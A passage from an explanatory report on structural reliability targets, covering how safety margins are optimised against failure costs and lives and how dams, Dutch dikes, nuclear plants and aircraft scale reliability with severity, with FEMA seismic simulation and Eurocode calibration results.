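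In the example, ignoring this advice and keeping the failure probability at 1 in 10,000 requires a margin of 2.76 and raises the total cost by only about 5%, from 27.3 to 28.6. The case for a lower target is stronger when load and resistance are lognormal, because the required strength then grows exponentially with βσ.

Reducing the uncertainty can be worth far more than choosing the right target. In the example, the total cost is 27.3 when a is 0.3 and 10.2 when it is 0.1. A designer could spend up to 17 on soil tests, load measurements or better models that brought a down to 0.1. That is nearly twice the cost of the whole margin in the well-understood case.

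The table stops at ρ = 10. If ρ is higher and the loss is large in absolute terms, JCSS classes the consequences as extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built. The condition on absolute loss excludes cheap structures, such as a mast whose failure would damage equipment worth 15 times its price. ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), the international standard for setting such targets, similarly requires special adaptation where the consequences could be extreme. It gives nuclear plants and some offshore oil and gas platforms as examples.

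Vrouwenvelder's equation would almost never lead anyone to abandon a project. If a failure costs 10 billion instead of 10,000, the best margin is only 2.5 times as large, and the margin and expected loss together cost 24 instead of 10. Almost any useful structure would be worth that. This depends on the assumption that more margin can always make failure less likely.

Extra strength does not prevent some failures. Suppose a gross error, such as leaving out a connection, brings down one structure in a million each year, however strong its beams are. When a failure costs 10,000, this adds 0.01 to the expected loss. When a failure costs 10 billion, it adds 10,000, which is hundreds of times the cost of the margin. Köhler shows that such risks do not change the best margin, which depends only on how much the failure probability falls when strength is added. They can still affect whether the structure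 should be built, or whether money should go into checking instead of steel. The constant expected loss in the example covers only failures that strength can prevent.

### Putting a price on lives

Deaths may account for most of the harm from a large collapse, so the cost of failure is incomplete without them. For the dikes, van Dantzig was reluctant to put a price on a life and preferred to ask how much the state was willing to spend to save one. That amount was not consistent across the state's other safety measures. The state spent very large amounts per life in a few cases that caught the public imagination and refused to spend small amounts in many others.

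The best dike height grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so any price on a life that van Dantzig considered acceptable made almost no difference to it. Adding 3% to the damage raises the dike by one centimetre. Doubling the damage adds only about 25 cm, although for the 1953 flood that would have meant counting about a million guilders for each death. Van Dantzig eventually proposed multiplying the material damage by a factor that would cover both lives and the disruption from a flood. The responsible authorities would have to choose this factor, because it could not be determined scientifically.

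Modern standards follow a similar approach with more formal rules. Under the ISO standard, designers can set the target from costs alone if a failure would not endanger anyone. If lives are at risk, the standard recommends the marginal lifesaving cost principle. Designers must keep adding strength as long as it saves lives at a cost per life that society is willing to pay. With the exponential tail, they can stop when the annual failure probability reaches

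P = a·C1 / (n·V·N)

where V is the amount society will pay to save one life and N is the expected number of deaths in a failure. This is the earlier optimum with V·N in place of the cost of failure. A designer who has already included every death at the price V will therefore meet the limit automatically, if both calculations use the same interest rate. The limit matters when the owner leaves out deaths, gives them a lower price or discounts the future more heavily than society does.

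The usual source for V is the Life Quality Index, which Lind and Nathwani (2012), in *Origin and Development of the LQI*, write as

LQI = E × G^0.2

E is life expectancy and G is gross domestic product (GDP) per person. The exponent makes a 1% gain in life expectancy worth about a 5% loss of income. In 2008, American GDP per person was about $43,000. A safety measure that lengthened the average life by 0.01%, or three days, would therefore be worth up to about $21 per person each year.

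At 3% interest, Köhler lists V as about $2.8 million for the United States, $3.5 million for Norway and $48,000 for Mali. These sums describe what a country can afford to spend on small reductions in risk, and Köhler warns against treating them as the value of a person. But they affect how safe a building has to be. If extra strength costs the same in Mali as in the United States, the highest acceptable failure probability is 59 times higher in Mali. Cheaper construction in Mali would narrow the gap. The ISO standard describes this kind of adjustment to national wealth and preferences as an advantage.

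Holicky and colleagues worked through these steps for the roof of an open stadium with 4,000 seats, where the main danger is snow. If the roof fell during an event, 2 to 25 people would probably die. But winter events take up only about three hours every two weeks, so the expected number of deaths in a collapse is between 0.03 and 1.7. They valued each death at two million euros and doubled the total to include injuries. A partial collapse would then cost between 0.57 and 7.5 million euros, for which the best annual β is between 4.3 and 4.6. If the whole roof collapsed, the cost could reach 28 million euros and the best β would be 4.8.

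The estimates of failure cost differ by a factor of about 50, but the best β varies by only 0.5. Holicky and colleagues conclude that errors in the failure cost hardly affect the target. That conclusion is reasonable for the amount of steel in the roof, but the failure probability differs by about a factor of ten between the lowest and highest β.

The low expected number of deaths also depends on snow load and attendance being independent. On a grandstand, the crowd is the load, so a failure is most likely when the stand is full. Köhler points out that the calculation has to allow for this. A roof and a stand in the same stadium could therefore need different targets, but a class based on the number of seats would not distinguish between them.

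### Does this permit too much risk to life?

Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019) warn in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* that the JCSS targets come from economic optimisation and do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. The ISO standard therefore combines them with minimum reliabilities based on lifesaving costs. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* follows the same logic, using the larger of the economic optimum and the life-safety minimum.

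But the minimum may be too lenient. *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* (2025) finds that criteria based on the Life Quality Index can lead to higher risks to life than current design practice does. For members whose failure could kill many people, it recommends deriving the target from the risks that society already accepts under the Eurocodes. For the stadium, the ISO minimum was an annual β of 3.7, or a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per year, while the first-generation EN 1990 gives 5.2 for its highest class, or 1 in 10 million. The stadium's cost optimum was well above the ISO minimum, but an owner could ignore the optimum and design only to the minimum.

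*Life Quality Index for Optimizing a Safety Improvement Program* appears to find the opposite, that the index leads to a higher target. But it compares the index with a cost calculation that leaves out lives, not with current practice, so both findings can be right. Pandey, Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Life safety in the Reliability-Based design and assessment of structures*, report that cost minimisation and calibration to existing practice give similar levels of safety overall. The objection is therefore strongest for the few members whose failure could bring down a whole building.

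Current practice may call for more strength than necessary, but it is still the safer guide for key members because the extra strength costs little, and making the margin too small costs more than making it too large.

A total cost can also hide a high risk to one person. If only one guard works in a remote building, pricing the guard's life adds little to the cost of failure. Some countries therefore limit each person's annual chance of death. Vrouwenvelder gives the limit as 1 in 100,000 multiplied by a factor that depends on the cost of safety and on how voluntary the risk is. If the factor is 1 and a collapse would have a 50% chance of killing a given occupant, the building's annual failure probability must be below 2 in 100,000. Pricing each death equally also leaves out the extra weight that some rules for dams and flood defences give to failures that kill many people at once.

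### What the calculation assumes

The logarithmic rule requires the designer to know how quickly the failure probability falls as the margin grows. Suppose the designer believes that a is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. Where a failure costs 10,000, the margin of 0.92 gives a failure probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is 100 instead of 1. Where a failure costs 100,000, the larger margin of 1.15 gives an expected loss of 316. The same error in a leads to a larger expected loss where failure costs more, even though the designer followed the rule in both cases.

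The tail may also fall more slowly than an exponential. Near many faults, shaking twice as strong is 2ᵏ times as rare. If a building's resistance to collapse is proportional to its strength and each unit of strength costs the same, the best strength is proportional to Cf^(1/(k+1)), where Cf is the cost of failure. With a k of 2, a failure ten times as costly justifies 2.15 times the strength rather than a fixed addition, and the expected loss also rises 2.15 times. The importance factor of 1.5 for hospitals would then be optimal if a hospital's collapse cost about 3.4 times as much as an office's, relative to the price of extra strength. With a k of 3, it would have to cost about 5.1 times as much.

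Engineers often cannot tell from data which tail is right, because a structure's safety depends on events rarer than any on record. The Dutch tides fitted an exponential curve well, but the highest floods tended to occur more often than the curve predicted, so van Dantzig suspected that they came from a different kind of storm.

The loss must also be finite. The best margin grows without limit as the cost of failure does, and if the loss is infinite, every margin has an infinite expected cost, so the equation cannot be used to choose between them. Very large finite losses also cause problems. Rackwitz's version assumes that society will rebuild after every failure, but van Dantzig noted that a large enough flood could leave the Netherlands without the means to reclaim its land. The loss would then jump, and the country could even cease to exist. Nobody could estimate the probability or the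 cost of such an event. Van Dantzig also doubted whether the expected loss was a suitable guide when there are too few comparable risks for good and bad luck to average out, but he kept it, mainly for simplicity.

The equation also assumes that one party pays for both the margin and the failure. A developer who pays for the steel but would bear only a tenth of the cost of a collapse chooses a smaller margin than society would. If a failure costs 100,000, the developer counts only 10,000 and chooses a margin of 0.92 instead of society's 1.15, which raises the total cost to everyone from 12.5 to 19.2. Private investors also tend to use higher interest rates than the 2 to 5% that Köhler gives for society, so they give future losses even less weight. A compulsory class can correct for both effects, but the committee that sets it has to estimate the costs and the tail for thousands of buildings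 before they are designed.

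## How do the rules for dams, flood defences, nuclear plants and aircraft account for severity?

Building codes give little guidance on the worst failures. The Eurocodes set no target for CC4, and ASCE 7 has no category above the one for emergency hospitals. A single failure of a dam, sea defence, reactor or airliner can kill hundreds or thousands of people, so regulators in those fields have had to decide how much less likely the worst failures should be.

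### Dams: choosing the flood

Most large dams have a spillway, a channel that carries floodwater past them. If more water arrives than the spillway can carry, the reservoir rises and eventually runs over the top of the dam, which can wash an earth dam away. Designers therefore choose an inflow design flood, the largest flood that the dam must pass safely. FEMA's federal guidance, *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013), ties the choice to three hazard potential classes.

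| Hazard potential | Probable result of a failure | Design flood |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least one death | Probable maximum flood |
| Significant | No deaths, but economic or environmental damage, or loss of vital services | 1,000-year flood |
| Low | No deaths, and little damage beyond the owner's property | 100-year flood |

A dam's class depends on what lies downstream, not on the dam's condition. A dam is high hazard if its failure would probably kill someone, even if it is new and sound. A dam in poor condition is low hazard if only empty pasture lies below it. FEMA wants states to stop classifying dams by size, because that can subject a small dam above a crowded suburb to laxer rules than a huge one in the wilderness.

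The probable maximum flood has no stated return period. To estimate it, meteorologists take the most extreme storms on record in a region and scale each one up to the most moisture the air could have held. They then work out how much rain such storms could drop on the dam's catchment, and hydrologists convert that rain into a flood flow. The result is an estimate of a physical upper limit. In Britain, where most of the method dates from 1975, at least eight recorded rainstorms have exceeded the official maximum rainfall. In the United States, by contrast, studies of single catchments have mostly lowered the regional rainfall estimates, often by 5 to 25%.

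The 1,000-year flood in the middle class reflects the limits of the data as well as the harm a failure would do, because it is about as far as engineers can credibly extrapolate from ordinary flood records. Many states have instead used a fraction of the probable maximum flood, such as half. FEMA recommends dropping this practice because half the maximum is a much rarer flood in some regions than in others. Fixed multipliers on snow loads had the same weakness.

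Suppose a small dam stands above farmland, where the 100-year flood peaks at 100 cubic metres per second and the probable maximum flood at 500. A simple overflow spillway passes roughly

1.7 × width × depth^1.5

cubic metres per second, with the width and the depth of water in metres. If the water may run 2 metres deep, the dam needs a spillway 21 metres wide as a low-hazard structure. If someone then builds houses in the valley, the dam becomes high hazard and needs a width of 104 metres, ignoring any floodwater that the reservoir can store. The owner could instead keep the old width and let the water run 5.8 metres deep, which means raising the dam by nearly 4 metres.

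Engineers call this kind of reclassification hazard creep, and it can be very expensive for an owner who has changed nothing. The remedy can also create new dangers. A higher dam releases a larger wave if it fails, and a wider spillway can send more water downstream during smaller, more frequent floods.

Designers can sometimes use a smaller design flood for a high-hazard dam, because a large enough flood would flood the houses downstream whether or not the dam held. They may design for the flood above which a failure would add almost no further harm. FEMA advises against designing for anything smaller than the 500-year flood.

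Britain has four categories, which Samuels, in *Are our reservoirs safe?*, takes from the Institution of Civil Engineers' guide.

| Category | What a breach could do | Flood the dam must survive |
|---|---|---|
| A | Endanger a community of ten or more people | Probable maximum flood |
| B | Endanger people outside a community, or cause extensive damage | 10,000-year flood |
| C | Cause limited damage, with negligible risk to life | 1,000-year flood |
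| D | Cause very little damage, with no foreseeable deaths | 150-year flood |

A dam above a single farmhouse would therefore have to survive the 10,000-year flood in Britain and the probable maximum flood in the United States. The law in England and Wales is cruder than the engineers' guide, dividing reservoirs only into "high risk" and the rest. About 84% of registered reservoirs are in the high-risk group, according to Taylor (2025), a housing minister. The UK and Welsh governments propose four legal classes, with more duties for owners in the top class and fewer in the bottom one. The public consultation had not opened by early November 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Reservoir Safety Reform Programme*.

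### Plotting failure probability against deaths

The highest American class starts at one probable death, and the highest British class at ten people in danger. A dam above one family and a dam above a city can therefore both be high hazard and have the same rule for their design floods. To distinguish between such dams, American agencies also use charts that plot the annual probability of failure against the number of deaths. The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which owns 360 dams and dikes of high or significant hazard in the western states, has had broadly similar guidelines since 1997.

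Its engineers describe each way a dam could fail as a chain of events and multiply the probabilities. Suppose the reservoir reaches a critical level in one year in ten. At that level there is a 1% chance that water starts to erode the foundation, a 20% chance that nothing in the dam stops the erosion, and a 25% chance that emergency repairs then fail. The annual probability of failure is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.00005

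or 1 in 20,000. The current chart, in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), has a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for failures that would kill up to ten people. If this failure would kill five, it falls below the threshold. If it would kill 100, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and the risk is five times too high.

Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the threshold keeps the expected loss at one death per thousand years. Beyond 1,000 deaths, the threshold probability of failure stays at 1 in a million a year, because the Bureau of Reclamation thinks that making such a dam even safer would take money from dams that are much more likely to fail. As a result, a dam at the threshold whose failure would kill 10,000 people has ten times the expected loss of one whose failure would kill 100. The bureau deals with this partly by expecting engineers to look harder for practicable improvements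 as the possible death toll rises. For levees, the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE, 2019) makes separate provision for cases with 1,000 or more deaths and a probability of 1 in a million or less.

The bureau justifies the starting value of 1 in 10,000 by comparing it with the average American's annual chance of dying, which is about 90 times higher. Deaths among old people account for most of that average, so the comparison understates how much a dam can add to a young person's risk. For American children aged 5 to 14, the annual chance of death is only about 1.3 in 10,000. A dam at the threshold could nearly double that chance for a child who would be certain to die if the dam failed.

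The estimates of deaths are also rough. The bureau's usual method uses data from about 60 past floods to predict what share of people would die, based on the flood's severity and the warning time. None of those floods suddenly hit a very large city, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of disaster where the chart matters most.

The chart does not replace design standards. The Bureau of Reclamation calls it a misuse of risk analysis to leave out a standard safety feature because the dam would still plot below the line. A new dam should plot well below the line. For an existing dam, plotting above it strengthens the case for spending money, but engineers can argue for action below the line or against action above it.

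### How steep should the line be?

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowers the tolerable probability tenfold on a line of slope −1 and a hundredfold on a line of slope −2.

| Deaths in a failure | Slope −1 | Slope −2 | Bureau of Reclamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
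| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million |

The Bureau of Reclamation says the exact slope matters less than the principle that dams capable of mass casualties should meet a higher standard. But by 1,000 deaths, the limits set by the two slopes differ by a factor of 100. Dutch planning guidance for chemical plants long used the steeper slope, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents killing ten or more people and 1 in 10 million a year for those killing 100 or more. These limits apply to the probability of *at least* a given number of deaths, which engineers plot on an F-N chart. FERC, which regulates most non-federal hydroelectric dams in the United States, uses both kinds of chart (FERC, 2020).

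Supporters of a steep line argue that people dread one disaster that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and that a government should respect this. They also point to damage that a count of deaths leaves out. A town can carry on after ten deaths, with neighbours looking after the survivors, but if most of the town dies, its hospital, employers and local government go too. Van Dantzig had a similar worry about a flood too large for the Netherlands to recover from.

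The main objection to a steep line is that it gives a death more weight when other people die at the same time, though the loss to each victim is the same. Suppose an agency uses a slope of −2 and will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death at a dam whose failure would kill ten people. To be consistent, it has to pay up to $100 million per expected death at a dam whose failure would kill 100. Moving $100 million from the larger dam to smaller ones could then save ten people instead of one.

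A line of slope −1 already favours people in large groups. Suppose a town of 1,000 people lies below one dam and a hamlet of ten lies below another, and the failure of either dam would kill everyone downstream. A slope of −1 allows each person in the hamlet to face 100 times the risk of each person in the town. This is reasonable because money spent on the town's dam protects 100 times as many people. Minimising total cost gives the same ratio if every death is priced equally and extra safety costs the same at each dam. A slope of −2 allows the person in the hamlet to face 10,000 times the risk, which is much harder to defend.

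The example also shows that the total permitted risk depends on what counts as one structure. The Bureau of Reclamation assesses each reservoir separately, even if two lie upstream of the same city. Two dams exactly at the threshold therefore expose that city to twice the risk of one. The steeper the line, the more the total permitted risk changes when an agency groups or splits its structures.

The better argument for a steep line is that larger disasters do wider social damage, but an agency can count that damage directly. If destroying a town of 1,000 does twice as much harm per death as destroying a hamlet of ten, the tolerable probability for the town should be half of what slope −1 gives. Slope −2 makes it one hundredth of what slope −1 gives. A government may still choose the steeper line because its citizens dread large disasters, but it will probably save fewer lives for the same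 money.

### Dutch flood defences

Until 2017, Dutch law set one standard for each ring of dikes, expressed as the probability of the highest water level the dikes had to withstand. The current standards apply to more than 200 segments of dike, dune and dam, and limit the probability of flooding itself. They therefore cover seepage under a dike and slipping of its banks as well as water coming over the top. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues report that these limits range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million per year.

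The government divided the rings into segments because the harm depends on where the dike breaks. A breach on one side of a polder (an area of low-lying land behind dikes) might put a suburb under 4 metres of water within hours, while a breach on the other side might flood only a few fields. Within a segment, the consequences are roughly the same wherever the breach occurs.

For each segment, analysts made two main calculations. One was a limit on individual risk, which says that nobody behind the dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The highest acceptable flood probability is then

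(1 / 100,000) / (share of people who stay × share of those who die)

If a flood would kill 1% of the people still in the area and nobody could leave in time, the limit on the chance of flooding is 1 in 1,000 per year. If three-quarters of the people could leave first, it is 1 in 250. The other calculation found the cost optimum, and the stricter of the two results generally set the standard. The result was rounded to a scale on which each class is about three times as strict as the one before, such as 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000.

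The government then tightened some standards where a flood could kill very many people at once or would hit vital infrastructure. The strictest standard, 1 in a million, protects the nuclear power station at Borssele. This approach to mass casualties is milder than a line of slope −2. Every resident first gets the same minimum protection, and extra caution about large disasters is then added as a separate, visible decision. All the defences must meet their standards by 2050.

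### Nuclear plants: a rarer earthquake and a stricter idea of failure

American nuclear facilities use seismic design categories numbered from 1 to 5, which are unrelated to the lettered categories in ASCE 7. Engineers assign each structure or piece of equipment to a category by estimating the harm to workers, the public and the environment if it failed and nothing else limited the release. An office at a nuclear site might be in category 1, while a reactor's containment is in category 5. Categories 1 and 2 follow the ordinary building rules, and categories 3 to 5 follow a separate standard, ASCE 43.

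| Seismic design category | Return period of the starting earthquake | Target annual probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,500 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 years | 1 in 25,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |

A nuclear plant's design should have at most about a 1% chance of failing in its design earthquake and a 10% chance in shaking 1.5 times as strong. On a lognormal curve, these two conditions imply a spread σ of 0.39 and a median strength about 2.5 times the design shaking. An ordinary building also has a 10% chance of collapse at 1.5 times its design earthquake, so much of a nuclear plant's extra safety comes from designing for a rarer earthquake.

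The rest comes from the definition of failure. For an office, failure means collapse. For nuclear structures, ASCE 43 defines four limit states, ranging from large permanent distortion just short of collapse to almost no damage. A wall that only has to stay standing can be designed to the first, while a wall that has to contain radioactive gas needs something close to the last. ASCE 43 therefore separates the harm a failure would do from the job the structure has to perform, whereas ASCE 7 combines the two in a single risk category.

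ASCE 43 also avoids the main weakness of a fixed importance factor. For categories 4 and 5, engineers multiply the starting earthquake by

0.6 × A^0.8

or by 1.0 if that is larger. A is the ratio between the shaking that is ten times rarer and the starting shaking. Near an active fault in California, A might be 2 and the multiplier 1.04. In a part of the eastern United States where strong earthquakes are rare but possible, A might be 4 and the multiplier 1.8. The target probability is the same at both sites, and the multiplier changes to reach it.

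For whole reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses guideline values of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactivity. Core damage can ruin the owner without hurting anyone outside the plant. The value for a release is ten times lower, and meeting it depends largely on the containment building, which has to hold after the reactor has failed.

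### Aircraft: from a nuisance to a catastrophe

The rules for airliners have the most explicit scale of severity. Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations requires system failures with worse effects to be less likely. It uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and official guidance in the United States and Europe assigns numerical probabilities to them.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
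|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure, one in a billion flight hours, from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, which was a round guess, and gave each an equal share of that rate. The figure is therefore calibrated to past experience, like the β of 3.0 for American buildings.

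An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 such failure conditions, each at its limit of one in a billion per flight hour, would have a 3 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe caused by its systems. That is three times the 1 in 10,000 at which the Bureau of Reclamation's chart begins.

The scale has no higher level for larger aircraft, so losing an airliner is catastrophic whether it carries 50 people or 500. The guidance for small aeroplanes has long been more lenient, with a limit of 1 in a million per flight hour for catastrophic failures in the simplest single-engine types. This is partly because private pilots would fly without a new instrument if the rules made it too expensive.

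At the catastrophic level, the rules require a low calculated probability and also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely. Since 2024, the American rule has also restricted pairs of failures in which one could stay hidden for more than one flight, because the hidden failure would leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster without anyone knowing.

Software is treated differently because testing can't measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The aviation standard, DO-178C, makes the development process more demanding as the severity of a failure rises. Developers have to meet 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. The Eurocodes similarly require more thorough checks for design mistakes when the consequences of failure are greater.

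### Comparing the steps

The table below shows how much the tolerable probability falls from one level to the next, and over the whole scale.

| Rule | Fall per step | Fall over the whole scale |
|---|---|---|
| American buildings, gradual failure (categories I to IV) | 2.4 to 4 times | 25 times |
| Eurocode buildings over 50 years (CC1 to CC3) | 7 to 8 times | About 60 times |
| American dams, low to significant hazard (exceedance of the design flood) | 10 times | No figure, because the top class has no return period |
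| Bureau of Reclamation chart | 10 times for ten times the deaths | 100 times |
| Dutch flood defences | About 3 times | 10,000 times |
| Nuclear seismic categories 3 to 5 | 2.5 to 4 times | 10 times |
| Airliner systems | 100 times | 1 million times |

The steps for buildings are thus similar in size to those for Dutch dikes and nuclear structures, and much smaller than those for aircraft. But the levels are not equally far apart in severity. The scale for airliners runs from minor incidents, such as a spilled drink, to hundreds of deaths, while nuclear categories 3 to 5 all concern serious releases. Only the dam chart has a number of deaths on its axis, so it is the only rule here that shows directly how steeply the requirement tightens as deaths increase.

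Cost probably explains part of the difference too. If one flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, adding a second that fails independently reduces the chance of losing both in the same hour to 1 in 10 billion. Most dams and floor beams can't be duplicated this way, so making them safer means paying for more concrete or steel. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a mistake in software that both computers share could make them fail together. The airframe has no backup, and the regulations set the same basic safety factor of 1.5 for every airliner, whether it carries 50 people or 500.

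The extra strength that a higher class requires varies widely between structures. A higher class adds 10% to the design loads for a European concert hall and 50% to the design earthquake force for an American hospital, while the small dam above the farmland needed a spillway with five times the capacity. River floods vary far more than the weight of a crowd, so a dam has to be made much stronger to achieve a similar fall in the probability of failure.

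## Do structures in higher classes turn out to be safer?

Calculations almost always show that strengthening a building makes it less likely to collapse. It is harder to show that hospitals are safer than offices by the margin the codes intend, because few modern buildings of either kind collapse. Most of the evidence comes from computer models, which leave out human mistakes. Damage from real earthquakes includes the effects of those mistakes, but few modern hospitals have been shaken severely, and engineers learn more from the damage about whether a hospital could stay open than about how close it came to collapsing.

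### Hospitals and offices in simulated earthquakes

FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024) covers the parts of the United States with the strongest expected shaking. In these regions, the shaking that ASCE 7 uses to judge collapse (the MCER) exceeds 1.5 times gravity for short, stiff buildings or 0.9 times gravity for more flexible ones. About 43 million people live or work there, most of them in California.

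The engineers built about 800 computer models of buildings from one to 18 storeys high. The models had wooden walls, steel frames with buckling-restrained braces, concrete walls linked by short beams, or steel moment frames, which rely on stiff joints instead of braces. The engineers shook each model with recorded ground motions and scaled the motions up until half of them caused a collapse. They divided that level of shaking by the MCER and adjusted for the character of the records to get the model's collapse margin. They converted the margin into a probability of collapse in the MCER by assuming a lognormal spread.

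ASCE 7 requires a building's strength to rise in proportion to the MCER at its site, and the models' strength rose the same way. The table gives results for four of the 31 building types, first at the threshold for very strong shaking and then where the MCER is twice as strong. In San Bernardino, California, the MCER is close to the second level for low wooden buildings and above it for taller ones.

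| Building | Category II, at the threshold | Category IV, at the threshold | Category II, twice the threshold | Category IV, twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden apartment block, 4 storeys | 4.7% | 1.5% | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| Braced steel frame, 9 storeys | 1.2% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| Concrete walls, 12 storeys | 6.7% | 3.5% | 26.8% | 18.6% |
| Steel moment frame, 9 storeys | 12.8% | 8.3% | 37.1% | 31.6% |
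| ASCE 7's limit | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5% |

At the threshold, 24 of the 31 types met the 10% limit when designed as ordinary buildings, and 19 met the 2.5% limit when designed as essential facilities. At twice the threshold, only six met the 10% limit and none met the 2.5% limit. An earlier study in the same series found the same trend for ordinary buildings, according to the Applied Technology Council's *Report Highlights*.

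At the threshold, every type of building was less likely to collapse in category IV than in category II. The reduction in the chance of collapse ranged from 35% to 72%, which is less than the 75% reduction needed to go from 10% to 2.5%.

FEMA attributes the rise in collapse risk mainly to the limit on how far a building can sway before it collapses. The braced frames in the study collapsed when one storey had moved sideways by about a tenth of its height, however strong the braces were. Stronger shaking pushes a building further, and extra strength only partly offsets this once the steel has yielded.

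The importance factor of 1.5 matches the 2.5% limit only if a building 1.5 times as strong can survive 1.5 times as much shaking. In the models, raising the design force by 50% increased the collapse margin by only 3% to 30%. For the 12-storey concrete building, the margin rose from 2.52 to 2.78. That increase alone would have lowered the chance of collapse from 6.7% to about 5%. The published figure is 3.5%, so the engineers must also have assumed a smaller spread for category IV.

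FEMA estimates that category IV would need an importance factor of about 1.8 for wooden buildings of three to five storeys, 2.0 for lower wooden buildings, and 2.1 for steel and concrete ones. These figures apply to building types that just meet the 10% limit in category II. They also assume that each further increase in the factor would raise the collapse margin in proportion. The first 50% increase did not do so, and the factors needed could therefore be considerably higher.

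### Hidden strength and the limits of the models

Safety reserves that the design calculation ignores can matter more than a building's category. A one-storey wooden building had a 24% chance of collapse at the threshold when the model included only its structural walls. An apartment building of the same height had a 0.7% chance, largely because its plasterboard partitions and outer finishes also resisted the shaking.

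But the importance factor does not make plasterboard stronger. Moving to category IV raised the collapse margin by 30% in the model with bare structural walls and by only 3% in the apartment building. Hidden safety therefore made both categories much safer but narrowed the gap between their collapse margins.

The results also depend heavily on how the engineers simplified the buildings. For a nine-storey moment frame, they commissioned full designs and analysed them in detail. At twice the threshold, these designs had an 8.1% chance of collapse in category II and 8.0% in category IV, so the higher category showed no clear benefit. The simplified frames in the table had chances of 37% and 32%. One of the detailed designs had far more reserve strength than the simplified method assumed. This suggests that the simplified results may be much too pessimistic for some real designs, although the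 comparison covers only one type of building.

Other omissions could make the models too optimistic. Most of the simulations used earthquakes recorded some distance from the fault. When the engineers used records from near the fault, the four-storey apartment block's chance of collapse in category IV rose from 1.5% to 5.7%. The study also left out interaction between buildings and soil, and its main set of records represents only one kind of ground.

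The Applied Technology Council's *Q & A for Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024) says that, judging by past earthquakes, most real buildings should do much better than the 10% limit. It adds that ASCE 7-22 requires greater strength than older editions did, particularly for flexible buildings. But it also says that no past American earthquake has shaken these four structural systems beyond the threshold, so its reassurance about the strongest shaking is extrapolated from weaker shaking.

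FEMA favours a higher importance factor for buildings whose collapse could release toxic material. For many other category IV buildings, it regards staying open after the design earthquake as the real aim, so a different limit on collapse might be appropriate. The Applied Technology Council expected a committee to draft changes for the 2026 NEHRP provisions and ASCE 7-28. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigate seismic risk through earthquake resistant buildings* lists very high seismic regions among that committee's possible topics.

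### How much reliability varies within one European class

In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) tested whether structures in a single class have similar reliability. They wrote 810 design equations for the middle level of safety, where the target β is 3.8 over 50 years. The equations cover nine combinations of material and type of failure, from steel beams in bending to piled foundations, with different proportions of self-weight, other permanent loads, and wind, snow or the weight of people and furniture.

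For each equation, they found the smallest member that satisfied the code and calculated its β. They gave common cases more weight, with concrete members in bending making up 40% of the total weight. The weighted average was 3.74, very close to the target, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46.

That standard deviation is almost as large as the 0.5 step in β between neighbouring consequence classes. Over 50 years, a β of 2.4 corresponds to a failure probability of about 8 in 1,000, and a β of 4.5 to about 3 in a million. The least reliable member is therefore about 2,400 times as likely to fail as the most reliable one, while moving from CC2 to CC3 is supposed to reduce the probability of failure by a factor of about eight.

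Suppose that members in CC3 have the same spread as those in CC2 but an average β that is 0.5 higher, and that both follow a bell curve. The difference between two members picked at random, one from each class, then has a standard deviation of

0.46 × √2 = 0.65

The CC3 member would have the lower β about 22% of the time. This can happen only when the two members are of different kinds. If an engineer designs the same beam for the same loads in both classes, the CC3 version is never weaker.

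Much of the spread in β values arises because the Eurocodes recommend the same partial factor of 1.5 for all variable loads, although snow is much less predictable than the weight of furniture. Köhler and colleagues searched for the partial factors that would bring the β values closest to a common target.

| Load | Usual factor | Factor that evens out β |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
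| People and furniture | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

With these factors, the standard deviation fell to 0.24. The CC3 member in the example would then have the lower β only about 7% of the time. The change matters most for light roofs. For a CC3 concert hall roof, the designer multiplies the snow load by 1.5 × 1.1, or 1.65, far below the 2.35 that would even out reliability within the middle class. Correcting the snow factor would improve such a roof's reliability more than moving it up a class.

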